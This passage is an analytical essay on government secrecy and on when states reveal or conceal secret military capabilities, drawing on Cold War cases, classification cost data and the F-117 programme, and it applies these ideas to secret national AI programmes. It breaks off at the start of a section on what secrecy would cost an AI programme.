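Israel has never quite denied having nuclear weapons, but other governments issue denials that nobody believes. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) call this "implausible deniability" in *Grey is the new black*, a study of covert action, in which a state tries to influence events abroad without admitting its part. In 1948 the US National Security Council required officials to plan such operations so that outsiders could not see the government's role and, if they did, the government could plausibly disclaim responsibility. Cormac and Aldrich argue that scholars have since confused whether people can see who was responsible with whether the government has admitted it. In many famous operations, people could see which government was responsible even though it had not acknowledged its role.

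In a secret paper of 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. An operation was untraceable if, at worst, nobody could prove that Britain was behind it. It was only deniable if there was some evidence of Britain's part but ministers still thought it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

A denial that nobody believes can still be useful. It can prevent escalation, because a rival that goes along with it does not have to retaliate openly. It can also send a message. President Nasser of Egypt knew so well who was running Britain's secret war against his forces in Yemen that he sent them a Christmas card. When journalists suspected Britain of arming Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union, the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny it because he feared that a denial would remove a reason for Moscow to seek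 a settlement. His refusal implied that Britain was doing more than it was.

Leaders also gain at home, where they can look tough without answering for the details. Cormac and Aldrich note that President Kennedy's approval rating reached 82% after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. This is weak evidence, since presidents often gain support in a crisis whether or not they have been secretive. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) offers another explanation, that governments use covert action to shape stories about threats for the audiences that keep them in power.

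Official denials can spread confusion. During Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, Western news organisations reported Moscow's denials alongside the evidence against them. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) argues that NATO countries have since become better at identifying Russian operations and responding together, but that Moscow still benefits from the ambiguity created when it does not acknowledge its actions.

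A research programme is harder to use as a message than a bombing or a raid. A country that has been attacked knows that something has happened to it, but a government can train an AI model without any direct effect on a rival. Officials who wanted to hint at a frontier AI programme while denying it would have to let the rival notice something else, such as a new data centre or a well-placed leak.

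### Deep and shallow secrets

In the cases so far, outsiders at least suspected that there was a secret. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, asks whether it matters if they suspect nothing. A secret is shallow if outsiders know it is being kept, and deep if they do not suspect it exists. For example, photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if no outsider has any idea that they exist.

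The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones in 1988, writing about disputes between private parties. She argued that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, because people cannot protect themselves against something they have no reason to look for. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the distinction to governments in 1996. Citizens who know that a secret exists can at least demand to see it, but otherwise they depend entirely on the officials who keep it. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, who they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out. A programme known to twenty officials in one office is a deeper secret than one known to twenty people spread across two parties, the courts and several departments.

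Deep secrecy also hinders records requests because, as Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy?* (2010) points out, people can hardly request records about something they have never heard of. Pozen concludes that governments can justify many secrets but very few deep ones, and recommends telling the public in general terms that secrets of a certain kind exist.

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argues that some policies citizens might well approve would fail if the government announced them, but that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they cannot see. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, makes the same point about elections, which cannot check officials if voters lack the information to judge them. Under Thompson's test, a government may keep a policy secret if the decision to keep it secret is public. Citizens can then debate whether that kind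 of secrecy is worth having, without learning the secret. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes a similar rule for legal opinions and orders, under which governments could not hide the extent of their secret law.

Thompson's test is hard to apply when knowing that a programme exists would be enough to tip off a rival. Suppose a government has found a promising new way to train AI models, and a rival would copy the effort if it learned of it. If the government announces that it has an AI programme and has decided to keep the details secret, it passes the test but reveals the programme's existence, which is what it needed to hide.

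A government could announce that it may run secret AI programmes without announcing each one. Before any programme began, the legislature could openly debate and pass a law that let the government start certain kinds of research unannounced, limited that power, and required disclosure after a fixed number of years. A rival that read the law would learn only that such programmes were permitted. The United States already does something similar with special access programmes, whose rules are public even when particular programmes are not.

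This rescues the principle but creates other problems. If the public category covers every kind of weapons research, a rival learns almost nothing about AI from it, but neither do citizens, who would be approving a secret without knowing its size or its dangers. A category narrow enough for a useful debate starts to reveal the programme. A law about secret AI research that was passed in a hurry would also suggest that a programme exists. The secrecy might fail anyway. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The general version of Thompson's test therefore gives a government a defensible reason to hide a programme for a limited time, but a much weaker one to hide it indefinitely.

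Making a secret shallow does not guarantee that anyone will control it. Condon, a law professor, objects that shallow secrets can also hide illegal conduct. Israel's arsenal is about as shallow as a secret can be, yet Cohen complains that Israelis still don't discuss whether to keep it secret. The Blog of the APA (2026), a philosophy publication, argues that a government invoking an emergency needs a principle that permits it to break the rules that normally limit its power. Thompson offers such a principle, but the public has to be free to use it.

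### Spy planes and flying saucers

People who notice signs of a deep secret may come up with their own explanations. In the mid-1950s most airliners flew between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, while the U-2 flew above 60,000. Around sunset its wings could reflect sunlight after the sky below had gone dark, and airline pilots reported fiery objects high above them. Air Force officers who knew about the flights gave the public other explanations for these sightings. This helped keep the aircraft secret but later added to suspicions of a cover-up.

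*The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's internal history of its spy planes, claimed that reconnaissance flights "accounted for more than one-half of all UFO reports" from the late 1950s through most of the 1960s. The National Security Archive later obtained a fuller version of the history through a records request. In 2014 the CIA advertised the claim on Twitter with the words "It was us", and HuffPost and other outlets repeated it.

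Secret aircraft surely caused some UFO sightings, but nobody has shown that they caused half. The sceptic Robert Sheaffer, on his blog Bad UFOs (2015), traced that figure to a footnote that cites only James Cunningham, an official in the U-2 programme, and gives no count of cases. Sheaffer also rejected the claim that the U-2 had led the Air Force to set up Project Blue Book, its long-running investigation of UFOs. The Air Force began Blue Book in 1952, three years before the U-2 first flew.

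The Pentagon's office for unexplained sightings published the first volume of its history in March 2024. The office found no evidence that any government investigation had confirmed alien technology, and concluded that people who claimed to know of hidden alien programmes had mostly misunderstood real classified projects or repeated one another's stories. But in June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had encouraged some of these stories itself. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave fake photographs of flying saucers to a bar owner near Area 51, the Nevada base where the military tested stealth aircraft. The Pentagon had left this out of its history.

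The 2024 denial may well be true, but the government had misled people about this subject before. In 2019 Gallup found that 68% of Americans thought the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling them, but only 33% thought that any UFOs were alien spacecraft. Many people therefore suspected a secret without believing that it involved alien spacecraft. The poll does not show how much of that suspicion came from the old cover stories and how much from films or a general distrust of government.

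### How much people mind

Americans tell pollsters that they dislike secret operations. In a 2012 poll, they were more willing to support open military action against Iran's nuclear programme than covert action. They may object to the secrecy itself, or they may expect covert action to fail or to be unsavoury. Myrick ran three survey experiments in November 2018 to separate these reasons, each with about 1,000 American adults, and reported them in *Why So Secretive?*. Respondents read about two invented crises abroad. In one, the government had told the public about its operation, and in the other it had kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated their approval on a seven-point scale, then learned how the operation had turned out and rated it again.

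| Experiment | Loss of approval from secrecy, before the outcome was known | Loss once the outcome was known | Gain from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Second | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Third, where experts said secrecy would not help | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.19 |

Respondents in Myrick's experiments preferred openness, especially when secrecy had no military purpose, but they cared much more about success. The experiments don't show that a government can risk exposure if its programme works, because Myrick told respondents that the government had kept quiet, not that it had lied. Her invented operations also clearly succeeded or failed within a year, which a research programme may not do.

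Surveys about AI are even less direct. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* cited recent polling in which nearly two-thirds thought government policy would probably not ensure appropriate use of AI, though it gave no sample size or dates. Neither question was about military or intelligence programmes, or about whether people would believe an official who denied having one. Respondents may have been thinking of weak rules for companies, or of a president they disliked. The results suggest that the public would be inclined to doubt a denial, but they don't suggest that secrecy is the reason.

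### Secret labels and convenient leaks

People can distrust officials and still trust secret documents. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge foreign policy information. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, participants read two real US government papers from 1995 on whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favoured intervening and the National Security Council opposed it. According to the Lowy Institute, the researchers switched the labels so that some participants thought the first paper had been classified and others thought the second had.

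*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that participants rated the quality of information slightly higher when they thought it was secret than when they thought it was public, with averages of 7.46 and 6.93 on a scale from 1 to 11. In the third experiment, participants also viewed a decision more favourably when officials had based it on secret information.

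It is less clear that they were mistaken. A reader signing as Dick Heuer, the name of a well-known CIA writer on errors in analysis, asked Richey for evidence that secret reports are no more accurate than public ones. A reader of Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013) argued that the author of a secret document can draw on all public sources as well as secret ones. Trusting information labelled secret may be sensible, but anyone who chooses which secrets come out can exploit that trust.

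In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen argues that the American government serves its own interests by rarely punishing leaks. Officials constantly leak classified information to reporters, yet the government had prosecuted only about a dozen leakers in its history. Senior officials often plant stories that they want the public to read without having to acknowledge them. Tolerating many unauthorised leaks keeps these plants believable, because if the government punished every such leak, readers would know that any unpunished story was a plant. The argument for consistently refusing to confirm or deny is similar, because if a government denied only false claims, outsiders could infer that the claims it refused to discuss were true.

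A planted story can be accurate in every detail and still mislead. An agency with a secret AI programme could let reporters hear about one impressive test while keeping the failed tests classified. Readers would know more about the programme but have a less accurate idea of how well it worked.

In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that American counterterrorism strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in about a year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, soon replied that it had identified at least 45 civilians killed in ten CIA drone strikes in Pakistan over that period. The CIA was still refusing to confirm or deny that it had any records about drone strikes, so nobody outside the government could use any such records to check who was right.

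## When a state gains by revealing a secret capability

Governments sometimes want a rival to believe in a weapon they have kept secret. A weapon can't deter an enemy or reassure an ally that has never heard of it. But an enemy that knows about the weapon can start work on a defence.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the problem with keeping a deterrent secret. The film's Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but it has told nobody, so the machine does not deter the attack. The real Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation, and Mahnken notes that it also kept the system secret for some time.

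Kubrick's machine would still have worked if everyone had known about it. Green and Long are more concerned with what they call clandestine capabilities, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an enemy learns of them. For example, the United States has reportedly used cyber and electronic attacks to make North Korean missiles fail, and North Korean engineers could stop these attacks if they found the weaknesses they exploit. *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (Long 2016) also includes some forms of signals intelligence, space systems and stealth.

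If an official told a rival "we can find your submarines" without proof, the rival might think it was a bluff. Proof would be more convincing, but it could also show the rival which weaknesses to fix. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, described the Pentagon's policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage". This leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

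### Green and Long's theory

Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition than in a crisis or a war. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that in a crisis, a military may need its secret advantage within days. Over decades of peace, a government is also trying to influence its rival's leaders, its allies and its own public, and people tend to side with whoever looks likely to win.

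In the theory presented in *Conceal or Reveal*, a state's decision depends on how unique the capability is, meaning whether the state has or could get another way to do the same job, and on how well the rival could counter it. States are more likely to reveal a capability that they can replace and that the rival would struggle to counter, and to hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter.

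Green and Long give an example of a capability that the United States had strong reasons to conceal. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington kept the programme secret because it had no other way to disrupt them, and the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily if they had learned of them.

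In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, and Moscow lied about how it happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing radio messages it had intercepted from Soviet air defence. The release showed the Soviets that the Americans were listening, but the intercepts were hardly unique. Changing their procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

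The theory is less helpful when its two variables lead to different predictions, as with a unique capability that a rival could counter only slowly. It is also hard to test, because outsiders know of a secret capability only if someone has revealed it, and the best-kept secrets are therefore missing from the evidence. Scholars who know that a government hid a capability may also be quicker to judge it irreplaceable.

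### Hunting Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, which they describe in an earlier essay, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. Strategists generally assumed that a country's missile submarines would survive a surprise attack because nobody could find them. But early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so most had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain into the Atlantic to threaten the United States.

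The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. Sound slows as the sea gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. These changes bend sound waves back into a layer of water where they can travel hundreds of miles. Once SOSUS gave the Navy a rough position, aircraft and quiet attack submarines searched the area. An attack submarine could sometimes follow a Soviet one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with Soviet submarines they were following at least three times.

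American leaders kept their ability to track Soviet submarines secret because they feared that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring inside the US Navy told Moscow anyway. The Soviets then built quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

By the 1980s the US Navy was saying publicly that it could hunt Soviet missile submarines. The newer Delta class carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect the submarines. The Navy said it would pursue them there, and it had new equipment for doing so, including sensors it could lay quickly near Soviet bases and ships that towed long lines of microphones. Civilian analysts were very sceptical, but the Soviets seem to have taken the threat seriously, partly because of what their spies had told them.

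This change from secrecy to publicity fits the theory, because the Navy now had several ways to find a submarine and depended less on any one of them. But the spy ring offers a simpler explanation. Once Moscow knew about the tracking, Washington had less to lose by talking about it. Stolen documents are also more convincing than a speech, because the government that wrote them didn't intend its rival to read them. The case therefore can't show that the Navy's public claims would have worked without the spies.

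Even then the Navy did not reveal everything. It reportedly tapped Soviet communications cables on the floor of the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and most of what signals intelligence contributed to the hunt remains classified. The theory predicts this secrecy, because the Soviets could remove a tap once they found it.

### Making a rival spend

Green and Long treat a rival's countermeasure mainly as a drawback of revealing something. In his 2020 study, Mahnken points out that a government may want its rival to respond, if the response is expensive and does little good. He uses the term "selective disclosure" for releasing information to provoke such a response. He contrasts it with classified programmes and with standard ones, which a government announces at the start.

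Mahnken suggests five questions to ask before revealing a capability:

- How much does the rival think it matters?
- How will the rival's bureaucracy react?
- How quickly could the rival counter it?
- How much effort would that take?
- How soon could the revealing state produce something new?

A state is unlikely to gain by revealing that it can break a rival's codes, because the rival can quickly counter this. It has a much better chance of gaining if it reveals a weapon that makes an entire air defence network obsolete.

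The B-1 bomber was designed to fly under Soviet radar, so the Soviet Union would need new interceptors and missiles to counter low-flying aircraft. American strategists expected the Soviet Union to buy them because it was already spending about 15% of its military budget on air defence. President Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977, but President Reagan revived it in 1981 and the Air Force bought 100.

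The B-2 stealth bomber began as a classified programme, with security ranked above performance, but the Air Force disclosed it in stages. It named the contractor in 1981, published the total cost in 1986 after members of Congress complained about a lack of scrutiny, and showed the aircraft to the public in 1988. The risk was fairly low because American intelligence had estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years. Some of the evidence probably came from Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who spied for the United States. A state without such sources would find it much harder to answer Mahnken's questions about its rival.

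It is unclear how much these bombers cost the Soviet Union. After the United States deployed the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8% a year, but the country had spent heavily on air defence since 1945. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed in 1987 that American bombers had forced the Soviets to invest more than $120 billion, but he was writing to Congress and had a budget to defend. Mahnken also doubts that the strategy would work as well on China, whose economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. The United States could afford to outspend the Soviets in some of these contests and still win.

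### The stealth announcement of August 1980

On 22 August 1980, less than three months before a presidential election, Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology. He said it "alters the military balance significantly". The announcement shocked the programme's managers. Brown did not reveal that Lockheed was already building the F-117.

Revealing stealth gave Carter an answer to critics of his decision to cancel the B-1. The Reagan administration later accused Carter's officials of playing politics, and it waited until just after the 1988 election to acknowledge the F-117. Mahnken agrees that Brown spoke partly to deflect the criticism, but says he also did so because the aircraft was about two years from deployment and would soon need more money than the Pentagon could easily hide.

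The stealth announcement probably did little military harm. *Aviation Week* had reported the first stealth studies in June 1975, and the Soviets were years away from a defence. Stealth was a reasonable secret to reveal on Green and Long's theory, even if the timing suited Carter's campaign. But Carter's officials had a conflict of interest in judging how much the announcement would benefit the country, because it might also help them keep their jobs.

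### Showing that it works

Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that military strength is hard to judge, so a state may have to demonstrate a capability before enemies or allies believe in it. Appearances can mislead even experts. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak observing that Soviet warships looked formidable because missiles and antennae crowded their decks. American ships were better but looked less impressive because their missiles were inside the hull.

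Demonstrations can also be dishonest. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union flew its few new bombers so that it seemed to have many more. The United States attempted a deception in the Homing Overlay Experiment, four missile defence tests between February 1983 and June 1984. The interceptor was supposed to destroy an incoming missile by hitting it. According to Mahnken, the test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much to try this. For the fourth test, officials left out the explosive but lit up the target to make it easier to find, and then reported a success.

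The Pentagon gave up the deception partly because the misses made it hard to present the system as reliable, and partly because discovery would have damaged the Soviets' belief in American technology. The *New York Times* exposed the plan in 1993, under a headline saying that it had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin. Soviet leaders did worry about American missile defence, but the Soviet ambassador's recollections, which Mahnken quotes, concern Reagan's announcement of the wider programme and don't show that the rigged test made any difference.

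Mahnken suggests that the United States could confuse its rivals by hinting at capabilities that don't exist. Like false denials, such hints would stop working if the government used them often, and rivals would doubt its true announcements too.

A safer approach is to show what a weapon can do and hide how it does it. Holmes suggests that a navy could prove its missiles can hit ships at a certain distance, without releasing technical data. On missile test ranges that satellites can photograph, China has built mock-ups of American bases in Japan. American planners can see what the missiles are for without learning how they find their targets.

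The United States seems to have done something similar with stealth in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained a list of the Western technology that Soviet spies were looking for, and the Americans allegedly used it to feed the Soviets false information. Green and Long think the Soviets learned enough to believe in stealth but not enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft, though the Soviets might have failed to build one even without the false information.

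### Revealing in a crisis

Mahnken thinks governments should usually reveal capabilities in peacetime, because crises are confusing and a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for a conflict. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu see more use for disclosure in a crisis. They built a mathematical model of an aggressor and a defender, two rival states unsure of each other's strength.

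Researchers have identified three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability. It might do so instead of applying direct military pressure, such as moving forces towards a rival. It might want to restrain a rival that is willing to run high risks, by making a war look harder to win. Or it might want to stop rivals from judging its strength by a smaller conflict elsewhere in which its forces did badly.

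The model assumes that a rational rival will revise its estimate when it sees new evidence. But a state in trouble also has the strongest reason to bluff, and its rival knows this. According to Jensen and colleagues, the political scientist Robert Axelrod saw little use in revealing new technology, because its main value lay in its effect on a war. His advice makes sense for a state that expects to fight, but a state that mainly wants to avoid war may choose to give up surprise.

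### A rule for the decision

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, can combine these arguments. A state gains by revealing a secret capability if the peacetime benefit is greater than *p* × *W* × *c* × *s*. Here *p* is the probability of war, *W* is the capability's value in a war, *c* is the extra chance of a countermeasure if the state reveals the capability, and *s* is the share of that value a countermeasure would destroy.

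| Situation | *p* | *W* | *c* | *s* | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| The state has another tool that is nearly as good | 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The rival can fix the weakness completely | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Crisis, with time for a countermeasure | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Crisis, with little time for a countermeasure | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 |

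Green and Long's two variables appear as *W* and *c*. In the second row, *W* is only the value that the capability adds to the other tool. The last two rows suggest when to follow Mahnken and when to follow the CSIS study. Revealing a capability in a crisis is dangerous if the rival can respond before the fighting starts, but otherwise the state may lose no more than it would by revealing it in peacetime. If a rival has already learned the secret from spies, *c* is close to zero because the state has little left to protect.

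So far the rule treats the probability of war as fixed, but revealing a capability may change it. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 on the same scale if war broke out. If revealing the capability cuts the probability of war from 10% to 9%, the state gains 10 and loses only 3.6 in expected wartime value, so it should reveal the capability even if there is no other benefit. If the probability rises to 11% instead, revealing the capability is worthwhile only if the other benefits exceed 14.4. A small mistake about how the rival will react can therefore matter more than everything else in the rule.

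Few officials can make these estimates. Programme managers want publicity because it helps them keep their funding, while security officers want secrecy. Green and Long add that even the Pentagon officials with access to all of the Pentagon's secret programmes may not know about those of the intelligence agencies. They propose a single committee for the Pentagon and the agencies, with its own full-time staff.

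### Which AI secrets are worth revealing

The evidence for these theories comes mostly from submarines, aircraft and missiles, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. A rival can copy software more easily than a bomber. The rule above covers only countermeasures, but a state whose rival copies its AI system also has to face that system. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange about Green and Long's article, discusses the risk of technology spreading. Announcing an AI system does not give a rival the trained model, but it may show the rival's researchers that an approach works, and a short description of a new training method could be enough for a rival with similar computers to copy the system. A government therefore has a strong reason to hide its methods, even if it reveals the results.

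A convincing demonstration is also harder to arrange for an AI model. An air force can fly a bomber past a crowd without showing how it was built. Outsiders who are allowed to test an AI model can look for its weaknesses and may be able to train their own model on its answers. If the government publishes only selected results, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious after cases like the Homing Overlay Experiment.

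An advantage in AI may last only months. Suppose the 10% chance of war in the starting case is spread evenly over ten years, and the secret will be worthless in six months whatever the state does. The chance of war in that time is about 0.5%, so the benefit needed to justify revealing the secret falls from 4 to 0.2. A state gives up little by revealing a short lead, but a short lead is also a weak deterrent because the rival can wait for it to end. Mahnken's last question is important here because a state that expects another advance soon can reveal the present one and still stay ahead.

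If an AI system finds an unknown flaw in a rival's air defence software, the government should almost always hide the flaw, because the rival could repair it once it knew. But if the system has found hundreds of flaws, the government could reveal one to prove the system's general ability to find them and keep the rest secret, much as the Reagan administration gave up some replaceable intercepts in 1983. The rival would then have to check all its software. If the rival had AI that could do this quickly, the government would do better to say nothing.

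An AI planning system, which combines information from many sensors and recommends how to use forces, is a better candidate for partial disclosure because a rival can't make it useless by repairing a flaw in its own equipment. Mahnken suggests revealing new ways of connecting weapons and sensors, because they force a rival to reassess the military balance. A military could use an exercise to show how fast its planning system works. But it should hide which data the system relies on and what mistakes the system makes, or the rival could learn to deceive it.

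A large programme to train a frontier model is the hardest case to judge. It needs big data centres and many staff, so its existence may not stay secret for long, and it has no single weakness for a rival to exploit. On Green and Long's theory, a government would lose little by acknowledging it. But a rival could respond with a programme of its own or try to sabotage this one. Jensen and colleagues list a state's belief that it will lose less by acting now than by acting later as one of the standard causes of war. Unlike a finished weapon, which can deter an attack as soon as the government reveals it, an unfinished AI programme may give the rival a reason to act before the programme is ready, while the government still has nothing to deter the rival with.

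## What it costs to keep a programme's existence secret

A government that hides a capability has to pay for guards, clearances and secure computers. It would pay for most of these even if it acknowledged the programme, because the technical details would still be secret. Hiding the programme's existence therefore costs only what the government spends beyond protecting those details.

Keeping a programme's existence secret adds expense. Officials may need a cover story and the props to support it, or a separate site where nobody notices who comes and goes. They can't advertise jobs or contracts, so they choose from fewer people and companies. Secrecy also causes losses that budgets don't record. Two offices may pay for the same research because neither knows about the other, and people who could have used the results don't know to ask for them.

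### What the American figures count

The closest published figure for the cost of this secrecy is what the US government spends on classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the US National Archives that oversees classification, put that spending at $18.39 billion for fiscal 2017 in its *2017 Report to the President*, 9% more than the year before. Companies with classified contracts spent another $1.49 billion.

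| Government spending, fiscal 2017 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Protecting classified computer systems | 6,590 |
| Security management, oversight and planning | 5,450 |
| Physical security | 2,630 |
| Personnel security, including clearances | 2,140 |
| Education and training | 836 |
| Classification management | 388 |
| Operations security and searches for bugging devices | 238 |
| Declassification | 103 |
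| Unique items | 27 |

The series began in April 1994 at the urging of David Skaggs, a congressman from Colorado. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) put the total for government and industry at $9.85 billion in fiscal 2008, so the reported cost roughly doubled in nine years, without adjusting for inflation. Changes in how agencies counted may explain some of that rise.

Each agency filled in a one-page form with nine estimates. Under the instructions in the CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2017), agencies could count a resource only if at least 51% of it went on classification. A guard who spent 40% of the year protecting classified files was therefore left out. Agencies also had to exclude counterintelligence, the work of catching spies. In 2021 the CIA released a copy of its own form, which shows the categories but no amounts.

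None of these figures isolates the cost of refusing to acknowledge a programme. The security management category covers special access programmes, both acknowledged and unacknowledged, along with accreditation, investigations of security breaches and checks on foreign ownership of contractors. The category's $5.45 billion total is not an upper limit, because agencies left out any special access costs they had already entered elsewhere on the form. It also omits the cost of delays and duplicated research, which are not security spending.

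The Information Security Oversight Office itself had little faith in the cost figures. It could not audit or reconstruct agencies' submissions, and agencies found it hard to separate the cost of protecting secrets from that of ordinary security for staff and buildings. *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018) suspended the reporting form. Mark Bradley, the office's director, called this the first step in a multiyear reform of the data, and wrote in the office's *2018 Report to the President* that he wanted uniform, accurate methods. Critics noticed the missing statistics, and Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) listed security costs first among them. The office waived the form again for fiscal 2020 and delayed its replacement by another year.

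The office has apparently published no government-wide total since. It now asks agencies what they spend on a few items, including clearance investigations, and the answers show why a new total would be hard to trust. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on these investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022 and just under $300 million in 2023. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) concluded that agencies were probably counting differently each year, which made the process "useless". The figure then rose to $983 million, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

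The $18.39 billion figure is a rough estimate of what the whole classification system cost nine years ago. It does not show how much of that was spent on keeping the existence of programmes secret.

### The F-117, before and after 1988

The history of the F-117 stealth aircraft better shows what hiding a programme involves, though not the cost in dollars. Lockheed began work in November 1978, the aircraft first flew in June 1981, and the Air Force declared it operational in October 1983. The Pentagon admitted the aircraft's existence only five years later.

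*The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993) describes how the Air Force recruited Al Whitley, its first operational pilot to fly the F-117 stealth fighter. In the autumn of 1980, a colonel met him in a room at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and asked whether he would put off staff college and stay at Nellis to fly the A-7, an attack aircraft that the Air Force was retiring. Whitley had to answer before he left the room, without knowing the reason or talking to his wife. He accepted, and some months later a senior officer finally showed him a picture of the aircraft he would actually fly.

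The unit used A-7s as its cover, and early recruits thought they would be testing the aircraft's electronics. But the pilots also needed the A-7s for training, because the cockpit was similar to the one planned for the F-117. The Air Force would therefore have had to spend some of the money for the A-7s even without the need for a cover.

It is just as hard to say how much of the base to count as a cost of secrecy. The Air Force rebuilt a largely abandoned airfield at Tonopah, in central Nevada, and the F-117s flew from it only at night. The base eventually had about 2,500 people, and chartered jets carried most of them in from Nellis each Monday and back each Friday. Families knew not to ask where their relatives had been, and for five years Whitley's wife knew only that he was away during the week.

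Secrecy also had advantages for the F-117 programme. When a fault stopped a flight on the runway, nobody outside the programme could ridicule the crew or press them to hurry. Pilots worked twelve-hour days because they had nothing else to do in the desert. An acknowledged programme would have had more visitors and more explaining to do, so a fair estimate of the extra cost of secrecy has to subtract what the programme saved by avoiding them.

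The cover began to fail in July 1986, when an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, on a night training flight. The Air Force closed off the site and would not say what kind of aircraft it was. Another F-117 crashed in October 1987, and an A-7 crashed soon afterwards. Reporters discovered that the A-7's pilot belonged to the same unit as the pilot killed at Bakersfield. It was apparently the last unit on active duty that flew A-7s, and outside experts worked out that stealth pilots were probably practising by day in these planes, which had served as the programme's cover.

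On 10 November 1988 the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117. Dan Howard, its chief spokesman, said the main reason was that the aircraft had to fly in daylight for the squadron to coordinate its war plans with other units. *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) cites unnamed officials who said the coming display of the B-2 bomber, on 22 November, was also part of the reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine later added that the Pentagon could no longer justify spending so much to hide an aircraft that so many people were discussing. Howard's reason is the most informative because it shows that secrecy limited the aircraft's military use, since commanders could not fully plan around a squadron that the rest of the Air Force was not supposed to see.

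Howard released one photograph and refused to discuss the aircraft's cost, size, speed, materials or combat role. Pilots began to fly occasionally by day, but little else changed at Tonopah. The weekly flights continued and staff still could not talk about their jobs. In 1990, the tanker crews who refuelled the F-117s on their way to the Persian Gulf did not have the aircraft's refuelling data. If most of the spending continued after the announcement, most of it had probably gone on protecting the details. Hiding the aircraft's existence cost less money and mainly hampered training and planning.

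Acknowledging the F-117 did give some details away. Five months later, *Aviation Week* published a grainy telephoto picture of one in flight near Edwards Air Force Base. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* recounts that the picture revealed the angle of the wings and the W-shaped rear edge, which the Pentagon's photograph had not fully shown. The first public display came in April 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*. In the Gulf War the following year, F-117s flew 1,300 missions without a loss. The disclosures evidently did not help Iraq, though the Soviet Union might have made better use of them.

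### What secrecy would cost an AI programme

No government appears to have published the cost of hiding an AI programme, so the F-117 can only suggest where to look.

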